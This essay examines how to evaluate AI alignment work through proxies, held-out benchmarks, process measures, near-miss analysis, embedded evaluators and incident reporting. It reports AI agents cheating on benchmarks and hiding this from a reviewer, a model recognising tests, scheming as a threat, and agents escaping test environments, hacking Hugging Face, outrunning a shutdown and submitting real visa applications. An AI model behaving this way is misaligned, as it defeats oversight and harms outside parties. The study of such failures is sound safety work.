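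On the chat task, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent a week adjusting existing methods. The best method also worked on math and coding, but another that did well on chat failed on coding. A third method had scored 0.78. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. Still, a funder who had seen only the 0.78 would have expected a much larger improvement.

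Ulurmak and Kurban describe four ways in which a proxy can fail, following a classification by the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant.

- **Regressional:** The best score is partly luck. Suppose researchers try 150 methods that all do nothing, and chance typically moves a score by two points. The best of the 150 will seem to improve the model by about five points.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Refusing more harmful requests is a good sign until a model does it by refusing nearly everything.
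- **Causal:** A method changes the score without changing what causes the harm. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats did this, and so do unlearning methods that merely hide what a model knows.
- **Adversarial:** Someone deliberately exploits the measure.

All four can affect the same piece of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and reward hacking. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated the benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the automated reviewer.

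### Held-out proxies

The main remedy for Goodhart's law is to judge a method on a proxy that nobody used while developing it. Machine learning researchers have long held some examples out of training to test whether a model has done more than memorize the answers. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes holding out whole requirements in the same way.

An average score can be a misleading proxy for safety, as in the example of a driverless car that learns by imitating people. Model A predicts human driving slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads, but when there is a rare obstacle, model A assigns a 50% chance to hitting it. Because obstacles are rare, model A can have the better average score and still be far more dangerous. The remedy is to set separate requirements, such as stopping at stop signs and avoiding obstacles, each with its own test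 situations and pass mark, so that better driving on empty roads can't make up for a collision.

Developers train on some requirements and hold others back. If *t* is a requirement drawn at random from the whole family, the aim is to minimize

P(average loss on *t* > τₜ)

where the loss measures how badly the model does and τₜ is the worst acceptable average for that requirement. In words, this is the chance that the model fails a requirement picked at random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a "mis-alignment gap," the difference between how badly the model violates requirements across the whole family and how badly it violates the ones used in training. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because a model that fails everything equally has no gap at all.

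They prove how much testing is enough to estimate the gap. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements, with ten examples of each, to estimate it to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95% confidence. A more sophisticated method needs fewer examples in total. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a developer might need fewer. Even so, Yu and colleagues found only 210 safety benchmarks to review, and many of those overlap.

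The rule of three gives a less demanding target. If a model passes all 30 of 30 new requirements, the upper limit on the share it would fail is about 10%. If it is tested on just one and passes, the limit is 95%. A single held-out benchmark is therefore weak evidence, though much better than none.

Chen and colleagues used several held-out proxies. For each kind of misbehavior, their agents optimized three to five benchmarks together, while another benchmark was kept hidden from them. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of the benchmarks, so an agent couldn't succeed by working only on the easy ones. The leading method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehavior. If the ten were a fair sample of such problems, the approach would fail on a new one at most about 26% of the time.

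Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor acts out varied scenarios with the model. These methods reduced misbehavior in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is good evidence for using several different proxies, at least for misbehavior that researchers already know how to measure.

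A held-out proxy doesn't stay held out if people keep using it. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released version's 72%. But this time Sonnet 5 had been optimizing the Petri score itself. The result shows that an AI system can quickly raise that score in a stronger model, but it is weaker evidence of better behavior elsewhere than the earlier Petri results.

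Interpretability researchers have also begun to judge their work by its results on practical problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete problems with checkable results. It values an explanation of a model's internal workings less for being convincing than for helping someone do something useful, such as finding out why a model behaved badly. The team could still fit its methods too closely to a favorite task, so it too needs held-out tasks.

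The testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a limit of held-out tests. Before releasing the model, Anthropic found that its rate of misalignment on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by altering the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested. A new benchmark alone would not have solved the problem, because a model that recognizes tests in general may also recognize a new one.

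Held-out proxies also can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Drawing requirements at random protects against overfitting to the ones used in training, but only within the family of requirements that people wrote down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a family that captures what people want. The choice isn't purely technical, because developers, users and people affected by a system may want different things, as LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*.

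Extending the results to much more capable systems is harder still. Chen and colleagues mainly targeted models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so even a model 4.7 times larger was small. They trained each one for about half an hour and did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

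Good alignment results on current systems are compatible with worry about later ones. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives, as a guess, a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

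Developers could still partly check whether proxies remain reliable from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict new failures in one generation from what researchers knew about the previous one. A developer could test ordinary proxies in the same way. It would record which methods score best on today's model and what misbehavior they should prevent in its successor, then count how often that misbehavior occurs in real use. After several generations, the developer would know which proxies had predicted reward hacking or deception. Those results would give funders a better reason to trust some proxies over others.

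## Process measures: judging how the work is done

Evaluators can also use process measures, such as whether screeners open the bags they are supposed to open. These measures are inexpensive, and evaluators can use them without waiting for an attack or a disaster. They are useful only if the work they measure reduces the harm.

### Structure, process and outcome

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the evidence about medical care into three kinds. Structure is what a hospital has, such as equipment and qualified staff. Process is what doctors and nurses do for patients, and outcome is what happens to the patients' health. The pandemic preparedness scores mostly measured structure.

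Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of care, but he noted that patients can die despite excellent treatment or recover despite bad treatment, and that some results take years to appear. An evaluator can judge the process of care immediately, but she needs to know beforehand that the process makes patients healthier.

Doctors in Michigan intensive care units, for example, adopted five steps for putting a tube into a large vein, including washing their hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that bloodstream infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a tube in place. The study had no control group, so other changes may have helped. But there was already good evidence for the steps, and infections were common enough to count.

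A study of eight hospitals around the world found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams began using a checklist. When Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals in 2014, the hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but deaths had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. Perhaps staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or perhaps the checklist never had such a large effect, but we can't tell which from the compliance figures.

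The benefit of better compliance is roughly

harm prevented = harm without the step × share of that harm the step prevents × increase in compliance

Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would get an infection without a certain step, and the step prevents half of these infections. Raising compliance from 60% to 90% then prevents another 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 infections per 1,000 patients. If the step does nothing, the benefit is zero even at 100% compliance. An audit measures only compliance, so the infection rate without the step and the share of infections it prevents have to come from other evidence.

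### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results.

| Kind of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
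| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols |

Airport screening is mainly procedural. A supervisor can watch a screener search a bag, but can't see the attacks that screening deterred. Wilson observed that managers in this position tend to care more about whether staff follow the rules than about whether the rules achieve anything. The TSA's behavior detection program was closer to coping, because a supervisor could not see what an officer had noticed about a passenger in 30 seconds. Managers could see how many passengers the officer referred, and at Newark they pushed for more referrals.

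Intelligence is mostly coping work, because both what people do and what it achieves are usually hard to observe. An officer may meet an informant alone, and much of an analyst's work is thinking. When intelligence leads police to a bomb, as it did with the air cargo bombs of 2010, the result is visible and the operation looks more like craft. But an agency can't count the plots it never heard about, so its visible successes are a poor measure of its overall performance.

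Alignment research is harder to classify, because its immediate results are often visible while its final result is not. A team that trains a model to cheat less can show its code, its data and the change in the cheating rate. Its work is production work if judged by that rate, but procedural at best if judged by whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Research that relies on argument, such as an essay on how a far more capable system might behave, is closer to coping work. A funder can read the essay but can't see how hard the writer looked for objections, and experiments on current models may not be able to settle whether the conclusion is right.

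A published paper shows only the part of the research that its writers chose to report. Chen and colleagues could catch their AI agents cheating because they had a record of every attempt, but few funders have such a record for human researchers.

Wilson also warned that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. In alignment research, that would probably mean more work on benchmarks and less on problems that models don't yet have.

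### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety.

An injury rate is strictly an outcome measure, since it counts people who got hurt, but BP's managers used it as evidence that they were running the whole site safely. Most of the injuries it counts are things like falls and cuts. A company can reduce these with handrails and gloves, which don't stop a tower from overflowing.

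The liquid level or the pressure had been abnormally high during most of the tower's startups in the previous five years. Workers had also reported that the tower's level indicator was faulty. Anyone who had tracked these problems would have had good reason to worry, even though the injury rate was falling.

After the explosion, the Safety Board called for better indicators of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts these indicators into four tiers. Companies count serious leaks in the top tier and smaller ones in the next. The third tier covers demands on safety systems, such as when a tower exceeds its safe limits, and the fourth covers routine work, such as finishing inspections on time.

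In 2006 the British safety regulator published a guide that recommends two indicators for each important safeguard. For an alarm, one might be the share of tests that staff carry out on schedule, and the other the share of alarms that fail when tested. If staff do every test on time and many alarms still fail, the schedule isn't good enough. Using both indicators is sensible because together they show whether the work is still achieving its immediate purpose. Explosions are rare, though, so it is hard to prove that such indicators have prevented any.

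### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows that even a relevant indicator can miss a serious problem. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated plants with color-coded indicators, and Davis-Besse's were green, the best color. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant.

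One of the indicators was the rate at which coolant leaked, which was relevant because a leak had caused the corrosion. But the plant's license allowed up to a gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the actual rate stayed well below that. The leak was therefore too small to affect the plant's rating, even though it destroyed the steel over several years.

Boric acid had also built up on the lid, and rust kept clogging air filters inside the reactor building. In a 2004 review, GAO found that NRC staff had known about some of these signs without recognizing how serious they were, partly because they considered the plant a good performer, which made them less suspicious.

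A process measure is useful only if someone has tested the causal link between the step and the harm, and if the measure is sensitive enough to detect the failures that matter. Engineers can test such a link without waiting for an explosion by testing its parts separately. They can check that an alarm sounds when a tank is too full, that operators respond, and that a valve then stops the flow. Alignment researchers can test some links too, but they know much less about how a catastrophe would begin.

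### Judging a piece of research by its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research (output-focused evaluation) and judging the process that produced it (process-focused evaluation). In his example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and try to understand its claims, or could consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith's idea of process is broader than Donabedian's, which would count a professor's qualifications as structure.

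Most people use both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

How far a reader should trust a paper that passed review depends on whether its producer was trying to deceive the reviewer. Suppose 20% of papers have a serious flaw. If the flaws are honest mistakes and the reviewer catches 90% of them, only about 2% of the papers that pass will be flawed. If the flaws are deliberate and well hidden, she may catch only 10% of them, and then about 18% of the papers that pass will be flawed.

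Carlsmith is mainly interested in alignment research done by AI systems. Human experts often have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may not have good reason to think this about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so reading the output may not be enough to judge it, even when the researcher is honest.

Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI's behavior carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. For example, if people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train an AI on level one and see whether it also does well on level two. Success would be some evidence that it will do well on level three. They could also examine the AI's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. But a scheming AI, one that deliberately misleads its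 developers in pursuit of its own goals, could behave well at level two to be trusted at level three. The method would then fail, so he considers detecting and preventing scheming an especially important part of judging the process.

### Testing a training procedure many times

In a short talk titled *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed testing the code that people write to train and align a model rather than the finished model.

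Researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data and simulated people. They would run the whole procedure in each environment, let the resulting model act there, and use a small program to check whether the model had failed. Failure could be any outcome the researchers can define, including the model taking control or helping someone kill everyone. No real people would be harmed, so the researchers could let a simulated disaster continue to its end.

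If the environments are random draws from a larger family, a procedure that succeeds in all of them will probably succeed in another draw. By the rule of three, 300 successes in a row would put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate.

Kalai acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the real world may not resemble any of the simulations. He argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than one careful imitation of reality, because the imitation may be wrong in an important way. That seems right, but all the simulations in a range can share a mistake. For instance, if none of them gives a model a realistic way to recognize that it is in a simulation, 300 successes are no evidence about how it would behave if it did recognize this.

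Cost is another problem, since the proposal requires training a model from scratch in every environment. Researchers could afford this for small models much sooner than for the largest ones. Even so, the idea is more promising than an ordinary compliance check, because it would measure what a procedure produces rather than whether the developer followed it.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the company's monitoring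 covers every internal use of the model.

Some developers have begun to let outsiders examine those procedures. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the risks from AI agents used inside four companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help competitors or criminals, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what it publishes. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees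 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These terms are better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have blocked the review, though it removed nothing.

METR published two further reviews in November, both based on extensive access to private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. A company can be fairly safe and still misapply its own rules, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing this from tests of a finished model.

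Readers of the other review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), still have to take a lot on trust. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to judge METR by its expertise and independence, which is again process-focused evaluation.

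Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails that test. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, it shares a building with employees of some of those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but it is harder to assess whether METR is independent. METR published an unwelcome conclusion about the threshold, which counts in its favor, but outsiders can't tell whether friendlier relations led it to overlook something else.

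### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on the four organizations' announcements and on long extracts from OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Organization | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
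|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
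| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These assessments check more than whether OpenAI ran its tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to assess how well the tests detect the misbehavior they target. This comes close to testing the link between a step and the harm, at least for harms that current models can cause. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and can say publicly if redactions of confidential material affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

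The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such conversations help assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

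The complaint is serious, given that the most important evidence at Davis-Besse was in details that staff had noticed but no official indicator captured. An assessor who sees only what a company has agreed to show can miss evidence like the clogged filters. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, have fixed subjects, and some last only weeks.

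Six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by the same date. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

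In Donabedian's terms, having an auditor counts as structure. A company can meet the December deadline regardless of what its auditor later finds or whether it acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on a developer's decisions. A more informative measure would be how often an auditor's finding delayed a release or changed a training run.

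### Using compliance to choose research projects

Someone choosing among research projects can decide which results to believe partly by checking whether each team followed good research practices. Decent evidence shows that a few such practices improve results. For example, Chen and colleagues found that optimizing several benchmarks together worked better than optimizing one. A funder can therefore reasonably ask whether a team used several benchmarks, kept another hidden, and recorded every attempt. A project that did none of these things deserves less trust, even if its scores are higher.

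Two projects that both follow good practice may differ greatly in value. One team might run a flawless experiment on a minor fault that developers would have fixed anyway, while another does slightly messy work on a failure that could lead to a catastrophe. A checklist of good practice would favor the flawless experiment, so it can't replace a judgment about which problem matters more.

Audits of developers can also help by showing where a safeguard is missing. Suppose researchers have built a monitor that stops 80% of an AI agent's dangerous actions, but an assessor finds that the company uses it on only half of its agents. If danger is spread evenly among the agents, the monitor stops 40% of dangerous actions. Research that raised the monitor's success rate to 90% would increase this to 45%, while using the existing monitor on every agent would increase it to 80%. The company should therefore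 extend the monitor before anyone funds a better one. This calculation depends on the 80% success rate, which has to come from testing the monitor against dangerous actions.

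## Near misses and incident reports

Companies can also learn how well their safeguards work from cases where only some of them fail. Suppose three safeguards stand between a fault and a disaster, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. Out of a million faults, exactly one safeguard will fail in about 29,000 cases, exactly two will fail in about 300, and all three will fail in about one case. An evaluator who counts partial failures will have hundreds of cases to study within the first 10,000 faults, even though she will probably not have seen a disaster by then.

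Double failures are especially informative because they test whether the safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards fail together 50 times in the first 10,000 faults, when about three double failures were expected, they probably share a weakness, and a disaster is more likely than the estimated one in a million.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this kind of analysis since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Its analysts look for events that could have led to core damage, which happens when a reactor's fuel overheats.

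Analysts start with a risk model of the nuclear plant. The model begins with something going wrong, such as a storm cutting off outside power, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding the chances of all the paths that end in core damage gives the total risk.

The analysts then adjust the model to match the event. They set the failure probability to 1 for anything that failed and leave it unchanged for anything that worked, because what worked might have failed on another day.

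Most of the precursors in a list for 2024 from the NRC involved faulty emergency diesel generators, including one at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania with a duration of 96 days. Here is a simplified version of the calculation with invented numbers. A plant has two generators, and one is out of order for 96 days. The plant loses outside power about 0.03 times a year, so the chance of a loss during those 96 days is 0.03 × 96/365, or 0.0079. The working generator fails 5% of the time. If the plant has no power at all, operators fail to restore it before the core overheats 2% of the time. The chance of core damage is

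0.0079 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 7.9 in a million

With both generators in order, they would both fail 0.4% of the time, so the chance would be

0.0079 × 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.6 in a million

The broken generator therefore raised the probability of core damage by about 7.3 in a million. The NRC calls a fault like this a precursor if it adds at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it adds at least one in a thousand.

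If a storm does cut off the power, the probability of losing power becomes 1 in the calculation. Even if both generators start, the chance of core damage is 1 × 0.004 × 0.02, or 80 in a million. The cutoff for counting such an event as a precursor varies between plants and can be higher than one in a million, so that analysts spend their time on the more serious events.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a corroded reactor lid, which was a significant accident precursor. NRC analysts estimated that the corrosion had added about six in a thousand to the chance of core damage, although the plant's official indicators were green.

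Precursors are far more informative than the absence of accidents. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so ten years without core damage would give about 900 reactor-years. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the risk at about one in 300 per reactor per year. The NRC's goal is about one in 10,000, so a clean record of that length can't establish whether plants meet it. Analysts can use precursors to identify which equipment brings plants closest to an accident. The main weakness is that they can calculate the risk only from accident paths that somebody has put in the model.

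### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse also had an important near miss on 24 September 1977. A false signal closed a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. According to the NRC, the relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open, so the reactor kept losing coolant.

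The operators shut the reactor down. As the pressure fell, the remaining coolant began to boil, and the water level in a tank connected to the reactor rose to its maximum. The operators wrongly concluded from this level that there was plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. After 20 to 25 minutes they realized that the valve was stuck and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and there was no serious damage.

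On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling water. But this reactor had been running at nearly full power, and the leak lasted more than two hours. About half of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in an essay titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

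Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 event. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. But the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that nobody had told other plants what their operators should do. The warning was correct and on file more than a year before the accident, but it made no difference because nobody made sure it reached the people who needed it.

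### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the near miss to the airline, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

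In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a national program to collect such reports. Few pilots used it, because they would have been confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It has since received more than two million from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

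NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets other conditions. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots who have made a mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it quickly. They can also see that somebody reads the reports, because NASA uses them to write safety alerts and a monthly bulletin.

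### When a near miss makes people bolder

People can hear about a near miss and draw the wrong conclusion. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to see near misses as successes and so feel safer after one.

In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people operating a simulated Mars rover to decide whether to drive on in bad weather. Everyone received data on past failures, and the group that also read a paragraph about near misses was more willing to take the risk. In other research, students and NASA staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft. They rated the manager about as highly when the spacecraft survived only by luck as when nothing had gone wrong.

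Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous storms are to a rover, surviving three of them is evidence about the risk. But if storms have disabled 40 out of 100 earlier rovers, three more survivors lower the estimated risk only from 40% to 39%, which doesn't justify driving through a storm that seemed too dangerous before.

NASA managers made a mistake of this kind with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle on many flights, and because every damaged shuttle returned safely, managers gradually began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, foam made a hole in the left wing of *Columbia*. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

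In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that people became complacent after near misses that seemed to show resilience, but that emphasizing how close the disaster had come countered this effect. The NRC's method includes this correction because analysts never treat a safeguard that worked as one that was certain to work.

### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers have often tried to predict serious accidents by counting small ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that out of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies and found that for each serious injury there were 10 minor ones, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage.

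Nearly everyone agrees that small accidents outnumber large ones, but people disagree about whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones in the same proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his ratio, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

American workplace statistics support the critics. Between 2012 and 2022, the rate of recorded nonfatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.4 to 2.7 per 100 full-time workers, but the rate of fatal injuries rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per 100,000. Some of the fall may be due to employers leaving more injuries unrecorded, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of nonfatal to fatal injuries.

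Heinrich's defenders can reply that he was writing about accidents of the same kind, which is a much better claim. Unlike paper cuts, incidents in which a relief valve briefly sticks open give some evidence about how likely one is to stick open for hours, because the first part of the accident is the same.

### When more reports mean fewer incidents

Even a well-chosen type of near miss can be hard to count. Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses in a year and its staff report 10% of them. The next year it promises not to punish anyone who reports. Near misses fall to 600, but staff now report half of them, so reports rise from 100 to 300. Anyone who judged the company by its reports would think near misses had tripled, when they had fallen by 40%. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would also have a reason to discourage reporting.

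A company can also attribute a rise in reported incidents to better reporting when safety has actually worsened. Recorded errors by American air traffic controllers rose by 53% in the 2010 fiscal year, soon after the FAA introduced a confidential reporting program for controllers. The FAA attributed the increase to better reporting. The Transportation Department's inspector general disagreed, because errors had also risen sharply at centers where software had long detected them automatically. Evaluators need a count of incidents that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report them.

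### AI agents that left their test environments

AI developers now have plenty of incidents to study. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot."

An earlier warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and the break-in followed within days. As with the stuck valve in 1977, somebody in the organization had the relevant information, but it didn't reach those making the decisions.

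OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

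OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. In its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. One incident disproved that assumption, which months without an incident could never have proved. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new safeguards, which include a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

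Other companies have disclosed incidents. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

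In September, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That number is alarming but nearly impossible to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, what the companies counted as an incident, and how much they had stepped up their search since July.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant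 partly to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy.

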